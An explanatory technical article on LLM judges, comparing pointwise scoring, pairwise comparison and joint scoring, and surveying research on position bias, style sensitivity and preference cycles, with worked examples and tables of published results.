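# Pointwise scores, pairwise comparisons and preference cycles in LLM evaluation

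## Scoring, comparing and the question of cycles

An LLM judge is a large language model used to evaluate the output of a model, often a different one. Developers use such judges for open-ended work like essays or advice, where many answers are acceptable and human readers would be slow and expensive. A judge can score each response, or it can read two responses and pick the better one. Developers can also turn scores into comparisons by letting the higher score win. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (ICML 2025), Xu, Ruis and colleagues found that LLM judges' direct comparisons sometimes form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. They left open whether comparisons computed from scores can do the same.

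### Three ways to ask a judge

The prompt "Why does bread dough rise?" might receive three responses. Response A explains that yeast gives off carbon dioxide and that the gluten in the dough traps the gas. Response B mentions only the yeast and the gas. Response C is long and friendly, but it says the dough rises mostly because the kitchen is warm.

In pointwise scoring, the judge sees one response and gives it a score. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the judge rate a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, giving its reasoning first and then a single integer. The three bread responses need three separate calls, and the judge doesn't see A when it scores B. Suppose A scores 8, and B and C each score 6.

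In pairwise comparison, the judge receives two responses and picks the better one or declares a tie. Some prompts don't allow ties. For example, Xu and colleagues used a prompt from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of how well models follow instructions, that lets the judge output only the identifier of the better response. The bread example again needs three calls (A with B, B with C, A with C), but the number of calls grows faster than with scoring. Scoring 20 responses takes 20 calls, while comparing every pair takes 190. Evaluators often double the number of comparisons by running each pair in both orders, because judges show position bias, a tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt.

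Joint scoring is a hybrid in which the judge sees two responses in one prompt and gives each a score. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, call this "pairwise scoring" and average the scores over the two orders. In this format, a response's score can depend on the response it is paired with. B may get a 5 next to A, whose explanation is fuller, and a 7 next to C, whose explanation is wrong, whereas the pointwise judge gave B a single 6 for every comparison.

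| Format | What the judge reads in one call | Possible output for the bread responses |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise scoring | One response | A: 8. B: 6. C: 6. |
| Pairwise comparison | Two responses | A over B. B over C. A over C. |
| Joint scoring | Two responses | A 8, B 5. B 7, C 6. A 8, C 6. |

To convert scores into comparisons, let $s(A)$ be the score of A. A beats B if $s(A) > s(B)$, B beats A if $s(A) < s(B)$, and the two tie if $s(A) = s(B)$. The result is called a derived preference because the judge wasn't asked to compare A and B. The pointwise scores above imply that A beats B, A beats C, and B ties with C.

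Researchers use this rule routinely. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) has judges rate single outputs from 1 to 5, treats the output with the higher score as the winner, and checks that result against human labels. Scoring judges and comparing judges can therefore be evaluated with the same measure of accuracy. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) applied the rule to scores from 0 to 100 and compared the derived preferences with the same judge's direct verdicts on the same 7,000 pairs.

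### Orders, ties and cycles

Preferences are transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. The pairwise verdicts in the table are transitive. If the judge instead preferred C to A, perhaps because C's friendliness stood out next to A's dry chemistry, the verdicts would form a strict cycle: A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, with no ties. No ranking of the three responses would agree with all three verdicts.

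A milder problem is the intransitive tie, where the judge finds A and B too close to call, and B and C too close to call, but sees a clear difference between A and C. This need not be a mistake. Someone can fail to tell apart neighbouring shades on a paint card and still have no trouble with the two ends. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) argues that the same applies to LLM judges. On its account, the triad (three responses with the outcomes of their three comparisons) fits the judge's behaviour elsewhere if the gap between A and C is large enough for the judge to detect and the two smaller gaps are not.

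A weak order is a ranking that allows ties. The preferences derived from the bread scores form one, with A first and B and C tied below it. In a weak order, wins and ties are both transitive, and if A beats B and B ties with C, then A must beat C.

Three comparisons among A, B and C, each with three possible outcomes, make 27 combinations, and 13 of these are weak orders. The other 14 are two strict cycles (one in each direction), six intransitive ties, and six mixed cases such as A beating B, B beating C, and A tying with C.

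Papers define "non-transitive" differently, which matters when comparing their numbers. Xu and colleagues list 14 non-transitive patterns in an appendix, only two of which are strict cycles. They average the probability that the judge assigns to each answer over both orders, and record a tie when the result lies between 0.475 and 0.525. Brocai and Becker count strict cycles, mixed cases and intransitive ties separately. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) groups strict cycles and mixed cases under "circular inconsistency", so a high rate of circular inconsistency does not by itself show that any triad formed a strict cycle.

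All these definitions apply to three responses at a time. Without ties, checking every set of three is enough to tell whether any cycle exists, because, as *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (2026) notes, every longer cycle contains three responses that form a cycle themselves. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle, and if A beats C, then A, C and D do.

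The shortcut fails when there are ties. If A ties with C and B ties with D in the same example, the cycle of four remains, although every triad in it is mixed rather than cyclic. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by searching all strict wins for a cycle of any length.

### What a cycle spoils

Judges are often used to pick the best of several responses to the same prompt. In a strict cycle no response is best, so the winner depends on the procedure. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, Guan and Du (2026) run a knockout tournament in which responses are compared in pairs and the winner of each match advances, so n responses need only n − 1 matches. In a knockout over the bread cycle, the response that sits out the first match always wins. If A and B meet first, for example, A wins and then loses to C. Guan and Du accept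 that a hard draw can eliminate a strong candidate early, but they found this was rarely a concern in their experiments, which used eight candidates per problem.

LLM judges are also used to rank whole models. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two widely used benchmarks, compare every model with one fixed baseline and sort the models by their win rates against it. This takes far fewer judgments than comparing all pairs. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) needed 173,250 judgments per judge to compare 22 models in all pairs on 750 prompts, against 16,500 for one baseline. But the method assumes that a model that beats the baseline would also beat any model that loses to the baseline. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the ranking depends on which model is the baseline. Baseline A produces the ranking C, A, B, baseline B produces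 A, B, C, and baseline C produces B, C, A.

Rankings of real models do change with the baseline. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models 20 times, each time with a different one of them as the baseline, and only 20% of the models held the same position in every list. Cycles do not explain all of this, because Xu and colleagues found no strict cycle among the models once they had averaged the verdicts over all instructions and both orders. However, two models that tied head to head could still differ against a third. GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, with a win rate of 0.50, but against Claude 3 Opus GPT-4-Turbo had a win rate of 0.72 and GPT-4o had 0.68.

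Don-Yehiya and colleagues point to another cause, unrelated to transitivity. With DeepSeek-v3 as the judge, they measured how well the ranking from each baseline matched the ranking from all pairs, using Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that equals 1 when they are identical. Tau ranged from 0.957 with the middling Gemma 3 27B as the baseline to 0.818 with o3, the strongest model in the set. o3 beat every opponent on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and those prompts gave no information about how the other models compared with each other.

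Cycles also get into training data. Developers use a judge's verdicts to teach a model which responses to prefer, often through a reward, a number that is meant to be higher for better responses. No rewards can match a cycle, because they would have to satisfy $r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A)$. A Bradley–Terry model gives each response a strength and makes its chance of beating another a logistic function of the difference in their strengths. If the model is fitted to one verdict from each pair in the cycle, the best fit gives all three responses the same strength, so the verdicts do not help to rank them.

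Liu and colleagues write that cycles produce contradictory gradients in training, meaning updates that push the model in incompatible directions. They discard the comparisons that close cycles before computing any reward. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, likewise filter the data they use to fine-tune a judge, keeping about 80% of it. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) warns that a model trained on cyclic preferences in repeated rounds may oscillate indefinitely. The collection of preference tables for its experiments, built from the HelpSteer dataset, contained 118 cyclic tables and 4,924 strongly transitive ones.

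### The open question

Scoring each response separately avoids the order bias that can affect direct comparison, because each prompt holds only one response. Xu and colleagues grant this in their paper's limitations section, but warn that turning the scores into comparisons "may introduce new forms of non-transitivity". They tie the risk to the granularity and consistency of the rating criteria. Granularity is how many different score values the judge can give, or does give. Consistency is whether the judge applies the same standard to every response on every occasion. Xu and colleagues did not test this risk, but asked for future work on whether the conversion preserves transitivity and on which conditions make cyclic preferences more or less likely. Their list of non-transitive patterns includes intransitive ties, so their question about transitivity covers those as well as strict cycles.

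The word "new" in their warning is ambiguous, and its two readings require different evidence. A cycle could be new in the sense that it was absent from the scores. The scores 8, 6 and 6 put the bread responses in a weak order, so a cycle among the preferences derived from them would have to come from the conversion. Checking for such a cycle requires only the scores and the conversion rule, not another call to a judge.

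A cycle could also be new in the sense that the judge's direct comparisons do not contain it. For example, the judge might prefer A to B, B to C and A to C when comparing them directly, which is transitive, while the preferences derived from its scores form a cycle. Finding such a case requires an experiment in which the same judge both scores and compares the same responses.

Plain disagreement between the formats is different from both readings. In the table above, B and C tie on pointwise scores, but the direct comparison favours B. Wang, Song and colleagues count this as a "score-comparison inconsistency", along with the starker case in which the lower-scored response wins the direct comparison. Yet the bread example contains no cycle in either format, because the scores give a weak order and the direct verdicts give a strict ranking of A, then B, then C.

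## Position bias and what separate scoring removes

Evaluators check a direct comparison for position bias by running it twice, swapping the order of the responses the second time. The verdict should be the same both times, because the order is unrelated to quality.

### The swap test

Let $v(A, B)$ be the verdict when A comes first: +1 if the first response wins, −1 if the second wins, and 0 for a tie. The judge passes the swap test on this pair if

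$$v(B, A) = -v(A, B).$$

In the bread example, a judge that picks B over C when B comes first must also pick B when C comes first, and a tie must stay a tie. The judge fails if it picks the first slot both times, picks the second slot both times, or declares a winner in one order and a tie in the other. Detecting a failure normally takes both calls, although *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) investigates whether the judge's internal activations during the first call can predict one.

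Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, use a simple model to show why one order is not enough. Let $\theta$ be the strength of the judge's preference for A over B on content, and $\beta$ the strength of its preference for the first slot. The log-odds that A beats B are then

$$\ell_{AB} = 2\theta + 2\beta \quad \text{(A first)}, \qquad \ell_{BA} = 2\theta - 2\beta \quad \text{(B first)}.$$

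From a single order we can estimate only the sum $\theta + \beta$, so we can't distinguish a preference for A from a preference for whatever comes first. Using both orders separates the two, giving $\theta = (\ell_{AB} + \ell_{BA})/4$ and $\beta = (\ell_{AB} - \ell_{BA})/4$.

Suppose the judge slightly prefers B to C in the bread example, with $\theta = 0.3$, and has a first-slot bias of $\beta = 0.5$. The log-odds for B are 1.6 when B comes first and −0.4 when C does, so whichever response comes first wins. Their average is 0.6, which matches the judge's preference for B.

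Averaging works here because the model assumes that going first helps both responses equally. If it helps B by $\beta_B$ and C by $\beta_C$, the average becomes $2\theta + \beta_B - \beta_C$. With $\beta_B = 0.2$ and $\beta_C = 1$, that is −0.2, and C wins after averaging even though the judge prefers B on content. The two verdicts alone are not enough to distinguish this leftover bias from a real preference.

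Position bias can depend on content. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), judges always declared a tie between two identical plain responses, in both orders. Order effects appeared when only one response displayed citations. An evaluator therefore can't measure the bias on neutral pairs and subtract it everywhere else.

Averaging loses more information when the judge returns only a letter, without probabilities. In the first example, the two verdicts are "B" and "C", which average to a tie, and the judge's slight preference for B disappears. The combined verdict will always pass the swap test because it uses the same two calls whichever response is named first, so passing is not evidence that the bias has stopped affecting the results.

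Pointwise scoring avoids position bias because each prompt contains only one response. The derived preference between A and B depends only on the sign of $s(A) - s(B)$, which reverses when the responses are swapped. The swap test therefore cannot fail, as long as the evaluator obtains each score once and keeps it.

### Swap results for recent judges

Zhang and colleagues ran the swap test on 1,000 pairs from SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human ratings. Each pair summarized the same article. Three judges compared each pair in both orders and could declare ties. They ran at temperature 0 to limit random variation.

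| Judge | Pairs affected by order | First slot won both times | Second slot won both times | Other inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |

All three judges leaned towards the second slot, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on almost four pairs in five. Zhang and colleagues estimated $\beta$ at about −2.35 for Haiku, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where negative values indicate a lean towards the second slot. The DeepSeek estimate is compatible with no bias, yet order still affected 142 of its pairs. A judge can be inconsistent with little overall lean because its flips towards one slot partly cancel its flips towards the other.

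The result for Claude Haiku 4.5 does not hold for every task. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a benchmark of conversations with human preference labels. They measured how far the win rate for responses in one position was from 0.5. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.041, whereas the SummEval counts would give roughly 0.4 on the same measure. The prompts and material differed. Two summaries of one article may also be closer in quality than two MT-Bench responses, which would make position more likely to affect the verdict.

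Across the 21 judges, the measure ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. GPT-5.4 did worse than the older GPT-4o (0.083 against 0.045), although Norman and colleagues had switched off the reasoning that GPT-5.4 can do before answering. Among 16 judges, the median share of verdicts that changed with order rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on the harder JudgeBench, where the labels reflect objective correctness. For Llama 3.3 70B, the share rose from 7.7% to 25.3%, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more consistent on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

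Repeating a comparison in the same order does not expose position bias. Qwen 3 8B had the worst position bias of the 21 judges, but its test–retest reliability, which measures how consistently a judge agrees with itself across repeated runs, was 0.992 out of 1.

### Order effects with one response in the prompt

A pointwise prompt contains other things that have an order. Many prompts include a rubric, a list of what each score means, and the judge has to choose an option from it. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) treated this as a multiple-choice test and looked for a preference for particular positions in the list. This is a different group from the Xu and colleagues who raised the question about cycles.

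Their difficulty was that scores are naturally uneven. If most responses deserve a 4, a judge with no position bias will still often choose the fourth option in a list from 1 to 5. They solved this with a balanced permutation, which uses five rotations of the list (1-2-3-4-5, 2-3-4-5-1 and so on) and five rotations of the reversed list. Each score appears twice in each place over the ten orderings, so a judge that responds only to the descriptions will choose each place 20% of the time, whatever scores it gives.

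They ran six open-weight judges on four datasets: MT-Bench, Vicuna-Bench (another set of conversation prompts), HANNA (stories rated on six criteria) and SummEval. The table gives their results on SummEval, the largest of the four.

| Judge | Chose first option | Chose last option | Largest shift from criteria order, in points | Top-ranked response changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% | 0.39 | 41.0% |
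| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% | 0.46 | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 23.7% | 0.80 | 38.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% | 0.79 | 26.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.6% | 24.3% | 0.29 | 36.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% | 0.61 | 33.2% |

The direction of the bias depended on the model. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first option on all four datasets, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3.5-27B favoured the last, and GPT-OSS-120B was close to neutral. Changing the temperature did not affect the bias. An instruction to ignore the order left the average bias at 99% of its original strength, while adding worked examples for both ends of the scale reduced it to 66%.

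The criteria-order column comes from a separate experiment on prompts that ask for scores on several criteria, such as coherence, fluency and relevance. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues rotated the order of the criteria in the same balanced way on HANNA and SummEval, and position affected the scores in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. In the worst case, Qwen3.5-9B's average score for one criterion moved by 0.80 points on a five-point scale. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found a related effect with yes-or-no criteria. The small judge Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was more likely to answer "true" when it received all the criteria together, and the increase was larger for early and middle criteria than for those near the end of the list.

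The last column shows how option order affects a ranking. For each prompt, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues ranked four responses by their average score over the ten balanced orderings, and again by their average over ten readings of the usual 1-to-5 list. Across three datasets, the top-ranked response differed on 15% to 41% of prompts. Position bias may not explain all of these differences, because GPT-OSS-120B had almost no overall bias and its top-ranked response still changed on 21% to 38% of prompts. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues attribute this to variation on individual items, which an average can hide.

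Some of the changes could also be broken ties rather than reversals. At temperature 0, ten readings of one list give nearly the same whole number each time, so several of the four responses could share first place. Averaging over different orderings gives finer scores, which would separate them.

Averaging over three to five orderings gives most of the benefit of averaging over ten. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues measured how much closer averaging brought the scores to human ratings. Three orderings gave 70% of the improvement from ten, and five gave 87%. Ten readings of the same ordering gave only 8%, so most of the benefit came from varying the order. Random orderings worked about as well as balanced ones. However, the balanced average beat the fixed ordering in only 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, mostly for judges that had a strong bias to begin with.

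### Several responses in one prompt

Some evaluators save time by scoring several responses jointly in one prompt. The output looks like pointwise scoring, but the responses again have positions. Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, split such a score into two parts:

$$f(x, \pi) = \mu(x) + \delta(x, \pi).$$

Here $x$ is the query with its set of responses, $\pi$ is the order in which the prompt lists them, $\mu$ is the average score over all orders, and $\delta$ is the part of the score that changes with the order. With one response per prompt there is only one order, so $\delta$ is zero.

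When a model scores several responses together, $\delta$ can be large. Frohmann and colleagues had models score sets of responses from five collections, with each set shown in ten random orders. They then used the scores to pick one "chosen" and one "rejected" response, as developers do when they build training data. With the small model Qwen3-4B, two random orders led to different pairs 87.7% of the time. With GPT-5.4, the figure was 48.9%, but nearly half of its scores tied, so the result depended heavily on tie-breaking. The figure rose to 85.1% when the original list order broke ties.

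Averaging Qwen3-4B's scores over ten orders cut its rate only to 63.6%. Two responses have two possible orders, so an evaluator can easily average over both, but four responses have 24 and ten have more than three million. Frohmann and colleagues also trained the model to give consistent scores across orders, which cut the rate to 66.1% with one order per prompt.

Even with a perfect average over orders, $\mu$ can depend on which other responses share the prompt, and this dependence can create preference cycles in joint scoring.

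### Features that distract a judge

Showing two responses together can affect a verdict in a way that swapping their order does not correct. A direct comparison draws attention to whatever differs between the responses, including differences the judge should ignore, such as C's friendliness in the bread example.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested this with four open-weight judges, two Llama and two Qwen. They combined each judge's probabilities from both orders in direct comparisons, so a simple preference for one position should largely cancel out. They used a scale from 1 to 7 for pointwise scoring.

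The first experiment recorded which response each judge preferred in pairs from MT-Bench. A language model then rewrote the losing response to be more assertive, more complex and wordy, or more flattering, under instructions not to change its facts or correct its errors. Each judge then evaluated the pair again. Direct comparisons flipped in favour of the rewritten response about 35% of the time, compared with about 9% for pointwise scores. The gap was similar for all four judges and all three styles.

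MT-Bench has no objective measure of quality, so some rewrites could have improved the response in a way that deserved a new verdict. A second experiment avoided this by using 400 prompts with formatting rules that a program could check, such as a required number of paragraphs. The judges had to assess only how well a response followed those rules. When both responses followed every rule and differed only in style, pointwise scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases, while direct comparisons tied in 2% to 7%.

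A high rate of ties could mean that irrelevant features don't affect pointwise scores, or that the scores are too coarse to reflect most differences. Tripathi and colleagues have some evidence for the first explanation. They paired a response that followed every rule with one that broke between one and three of them, and made the worse response more assertive. The two larger judges became much less accurate in direct comparisons, especially when the worse response broke only one or two rules, but their pointwise accuracy stayed steady. If the scores were just too coarse, the broken rules would not have affected them either.

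Coarse pointwise scores do hide some biases, though. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) studied judges of recorded speech. One of them, SQ-LLM, gave louder and quieter versions of a recording the same score, but chose the louder one in 59% of direct comparisons.

Style can also move a model up a leaderboard. Tripathi and colleagues ranked six models on MT-Bench using Elo ratings calculated from wins and losses, then made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive. Those models climbed sharply when judges compared answers directly. The changes were smaller when judges scored each answer separately and the researchers converted the scores into preferences to compute the ratings. They did not use GPT models as judges, partly because they had used GPT models to write or edit the responses.

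Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Comparative Trap*, reached a similar conclusion with GPT judges, but only for deliberately misleading responses. They used 319 pairs from LLMBar-Adversarial, in which one response follows the instruction and the other looks better but doesn't follow it. All five judges in their initial comparison were more accurate with pointwise scores than with pairwise comparisons. The gap was largest for GPT-3.5 Turbo (52% against 36%) and smallest for GPT-4o (88% against 86%).

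On 1,131 ordinary comparisons from MT-Bench, four of the five models did better with direct comparison, and only Llama 3.1 8B still did better with pointwise scores. GPT-4o agreed with human preferences 69% of the time in direct comparisons and 52% with pointwise scores. Jeong and colleagues suggest that seeing both responses gives the judge useful context when neither is written to mislead it. Direct comparison probably also helps because it can separate responses that get the same pointwise score. Landesberg found that it recovered many preferences that pointwise ties had hidden.

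In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the average score gap between paired responses was only 0.19 points on a 10-point scale for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Both judges still picked winners in direct comparisons, but their verdicts were often unstable on questions where the scores barely differed.

Jeong and colleagues also read the judge's explanations for 100 incorrect verdicts in direct comparisons. In 64 of them, the explanation correctly described the weaknesses of the response the judge chose. So they had judges assess each response separately before comparing the two. On the adversarial pairs, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 49% to 71%, while GPT-4o's hardly changed. On MT-Bench, the method kept most of the advantage of direct comparison.

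### Distorted scores can still form a ranking

Separate scoring therefore removes the order of the responses as a source of error, but the order of the rubric and the criteria can still affect scores. These effects can make scores wrong without making the derived preferences cyclic. Suppose the bread responses A, B and C score 8, 6 and 6 under the usual rubric, and 7, 7 and 5 under a reversed one. The first ranking puts A ahead of B and C, which tie, while the second puts A and B level, ahead of C. At least one of these rankings must be wrong, but both are weak orders, because under each rubric a response has a single score that applies to all its comparisons.

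The rubric need not shift every score by the same amount for this to hold. It only has to be the same rubric, in the same order, for every response. The trouble starts if the evaluator changes the order from one comparison to the next. Suppose a third ordering gives A, B and C scores of 6, 7 and 7:

| Rubric order | A | B | C | Comparison taken from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 8 | 6 | 6 | A beats B |
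| Reversed | 7 | 7 | 5 | B beats C |
| Third | 6 | 7 | 7 | C beats A |

Each row is a weak order, but taking one comparison from each row produces a strict cycle. If each response's three scores are averaged before the responses are compared, A gets 7, B about 6.7 and C 6, so there is no cycle.

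## Cycles in direct pairwise comparisons

Published rates of non-transitivity in LLM judges' direct comparisons range from zero to over 90%. Some judges are more consistent than others, but much of the range comes from how researchers record ties and what they count. Researchers can tell whether converting scores into preferences increases or reduces non-transitivity only if they apply the same rules to the derived preferences.

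### Four sets of models on AlpacaEval

Xu and colleagues tested two OpenAI models from 2023, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, as judges on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions. They picked four sets of three models to be judged, some far apart on the AlpacaEval leaderboard and some close together. For each instruction, the judge compared each pair of the three models' responses twice in each order. An instruction counted as non-transitive if the three averaged outcomes did not form a weak order, which is a ranking that allows ties.

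The table shows the share of non-transitive instructions for each judge. The first figure uses the paper's tie band (0.475 to 0.525), and the second uses no tie band.

| Models compared (leaderboard win rate) | GPT-4-Turbo: with band / without | GPT-3.5-Turbo: with band / without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (51%), Qwen1.5-72B (27%), Mistral-7B (15%) | 3.98% / 0.25% | 21.37% / 1.12% |
| GPT-4o (51%), Qwen1.5-72B (27%), Claude 3 Sonnet (26%) | 5.96% / 1.24% | 22.48% / 0.25% |
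| Yi-34B (30%), Qwen1.5-72B (27%), Mistral-7B (15%) | 3.98% / 0.99% | 22.86% / 1.86% |
| Qwen1.5-72B (27%), Claude 3 Sonnet (26%), GPT-4 (22%) | 8.45% / 2.86% | 20.87% / 1.99% |

Averages of exactly 0.5 are very rare, so without the band almost every remaining violation is a strict cycle. Which judge looks worse therefore depends on the band. GPT-3.5-Turbo has two to six times as many violations as GPT-4-Turbo with the band, but does better on two of the four sets without it.

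This happens because GPT-3.5-Turbo mostly chose by position. Averaging its opposite verdicts from the two orders gives a probability near 0.5, which falls within the band and counts as a tie. Without the band, the slight preference that remains decides the outcome, and these preferences usually formed a ranking. Xu and colleagues suspect that they reflect other biases, such as a liking for long responses. A low cycle rate is therefore not evidence of good judgment, since a judge that always prefers the longer response ranks responses by length and never produces a cycle.

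GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were least transitive on the set with the most evenly matched models. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern across all possible sets of three from their 20 models.

### Measuring the size of a violation

Counting violations of transitivity ignores how large each one is. If A always beats B and B always beats C, the count is the same whether A beats C 49% of the time or never. Xu and colleagues therefore added a second measure, soft non-transitivity deviation, based on the Bradley–Terry model.

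If $\gamma$ is a response's strength, the model's probability that A beats B is

$$p_{AB} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\gamma_A - \gamma_B)}}.$$

Solving for the difference in strength gives the log-odds of the judge's preference:

$$s_{AB} = \gamma_A - \gamma_B = \ln\frac{p_{AB}}{1 - p_{AB}}.$$

These differences add up, so $s_{AB} = s_{AC} - s_{BC}$. Two comparisons are therefore enough to predict the third:

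$$\hat{p}_{AB} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_{AC} - s_{BC})}}.$$

(The paper prints this last formula without the minus sign in the exponent, which would make the weaker response the favourite.)

Suppose a judge gives bread response A a 90% chance of beating C, and B an 80% chance of beating C. The log-odds are 2.20 and 1.39, and their difference implies that A should beat B 69% of the time. If the judge puts that probability at 55%, its verdicts still rank A, B and C in order, so the count finds no violation. The soft measure does include the gap between 55% and 69%. It measures the gap for each of the three pairs using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart, and then averages the results.

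GPT-4-Turbo's deviations ranged from 0.112 to 0.143 on the four sets, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's from 0.259 to 0.265. This ordering does not depend on a tie band. GPT-4-Turbo had the same 3.98% violation rate on the first and third sets in the table, but its deviations differed, at 0.112 and 0.122.

However, a deviation above zero does not mean there is a cycle. The deviation is zero only when the probabilities fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, which is a much stronger condition than transitivity. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, the model predicts that A beats C 98.8% of the time. A judge that prefers A to C only 95% of the time departs from the model, but its preferences are still transitive.

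*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) similarly found that JEV, a text-comparison model tested on political science data, was more consistent in the direction of its preferences than in their size. JEV satisfied weak stochastic transitivity in 98.4% of 11,841 ordered triples, meaning that if A was likely to beat B and B was likely to beat C, then A was likely to beat C. Only 80.2% met the strong form, which requires A's probability of beating C to be at least as high as the larger of the other two probabilities.

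### Cycles that survive swapping

To find out how much position bias contributes, Xu and colleagues swapped the order of the responses and called an instruction consistent if all three preferences stayed on the same side of 0.5. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, over 96% of instructions were inconsistent. They then tried six prompts with GPT-4-Turbo on the most evenly matched set of models. These counts use the tie band.

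| Prompt | Consistent instructions (of 805) | Non-transitive among these | Non-transitive among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct choice | 217 | 1 | 67 |
| Direct choice with checklist | 227 | 0 | 64 |
| Reasoning first | 301 | 1 | 152 |
| Reasoning first with checklist | 268 | 5 | 172 |
| Reasoning first, ties allowed | 210 | 5 | 139 |
| Reasoning first with checklist, ties allowed | 181 | 10 | 183 |

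With the direct prompt, 11% of the inconsistent instructions were non-transitive, compared with one of the 217 consistent ones. Position bias is therefore closely linked to non-transitivity, although closely matched responses could make both more likely. Xu and colleagues also measured how much each judge's probabilities changed when the responses were swapped, and found that violations of transitivity were more common when the change was larger.

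A few cycles remained even when the position of the responses changed none of the verdicts. Xu and colleagues attribute these to the judge's criteria, which may behave like rock-paper-scissors when responses are close in quality. The evidence for this is thin with the direct prompt, which produced only one case, and better with checklist reasoning, where five of 268 consistent instructions formed strict cycles.

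Asking the judge to reason first made it consistent on more instructions but also more than doubled the total number of violations, from 68 to 153. In a different test by Wang, Song and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason, had a violation in 45% of sets of four responses, compared with 20% for Llama 3.1 8B. They suspect that training on mathematics damaged the reasoning model's ability to judge.

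Averaging verdicts over both orders of each pair reduced GPT-4-Turbo's violations by 17% to 44% compared with showing each pair in one random order. It slightly increased GPT-3.5-Turbo's violations, because so many of that judge's verdicts reversed with the order and averaged to near-ties.

### Judges that must choose a winner

A judge that cannot declare a tie can produce strict cycles when it is uncertain about close pairs. If coin flips decide the three comparisons among three responses, a cycle occurs 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible results are cyclic. Verdicts drawn independently from a Bradley–Terry model also form cycles, even though the model's strengths put the responses in a single order. If neighbouring responses differ by one unit of strength, so that the better one wins 73% of the time, about 13% of triads are cyclic. With a gap of two units, about 3% are.

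Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, found cycles at rates well below chance. They used 30 news articles from SummEval, each with eight summaries. Four judges (GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and Mistral Small 3.1) had to pick one summary from every pair on each of four criteria. Strict cycles made up between 0.8% and 4.1% of triads, depending on the judge and criterion.

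Yet between 33% and 67% of articles had at least one cycle. Eight summaries form 56 triads, so even a low rate per triad leaves many articles with a cycle. The cycles were also concentrated in some articles. When Mistral Small judged coherence, an average of 4.1% of triads were cyclic, but in one article 17 of the 56 were. Gupta and Kumar asked about each pair three times but do not describe swapping the order of the summaries, so position bias may explain some of these cycles.

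*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of human preferences between long answers to questions, reports cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. These figures are not directly comparable with Gupta and Kumar's because the dataset's transitivity test leaves out cases in which one answer wins both of its first two comparisons. Such cases cannot form a cycle, whatever the result of the third comparison, so leaving them out raises the rate.

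How often cycles appear also depends on the number of responses. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Blackwell*, used Qwen3-14B to compare responses to 100 prompts and looked for cycles of any length. Cycles became frequent once there were enough responses per prompt. They separately counted prompts on which no response beat all the others. The two counts differ because, even with a cycle among weak responses, one response can still beat all the others.

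For large sets, *JEV versus LLMs* uses a coefficient proposed by Kendall and Smith, which is one minus the number of cyclic triads divided by the largest possible number. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) favours the same coefficient because it can be calculated from the verdicts without fitting a model. JEV compared every pair of 80 responses and produced 639 cycles among 82,160 triads, or 0.8%, which gives a coefficient of 0.97. The average response was still in about 24 cycles.

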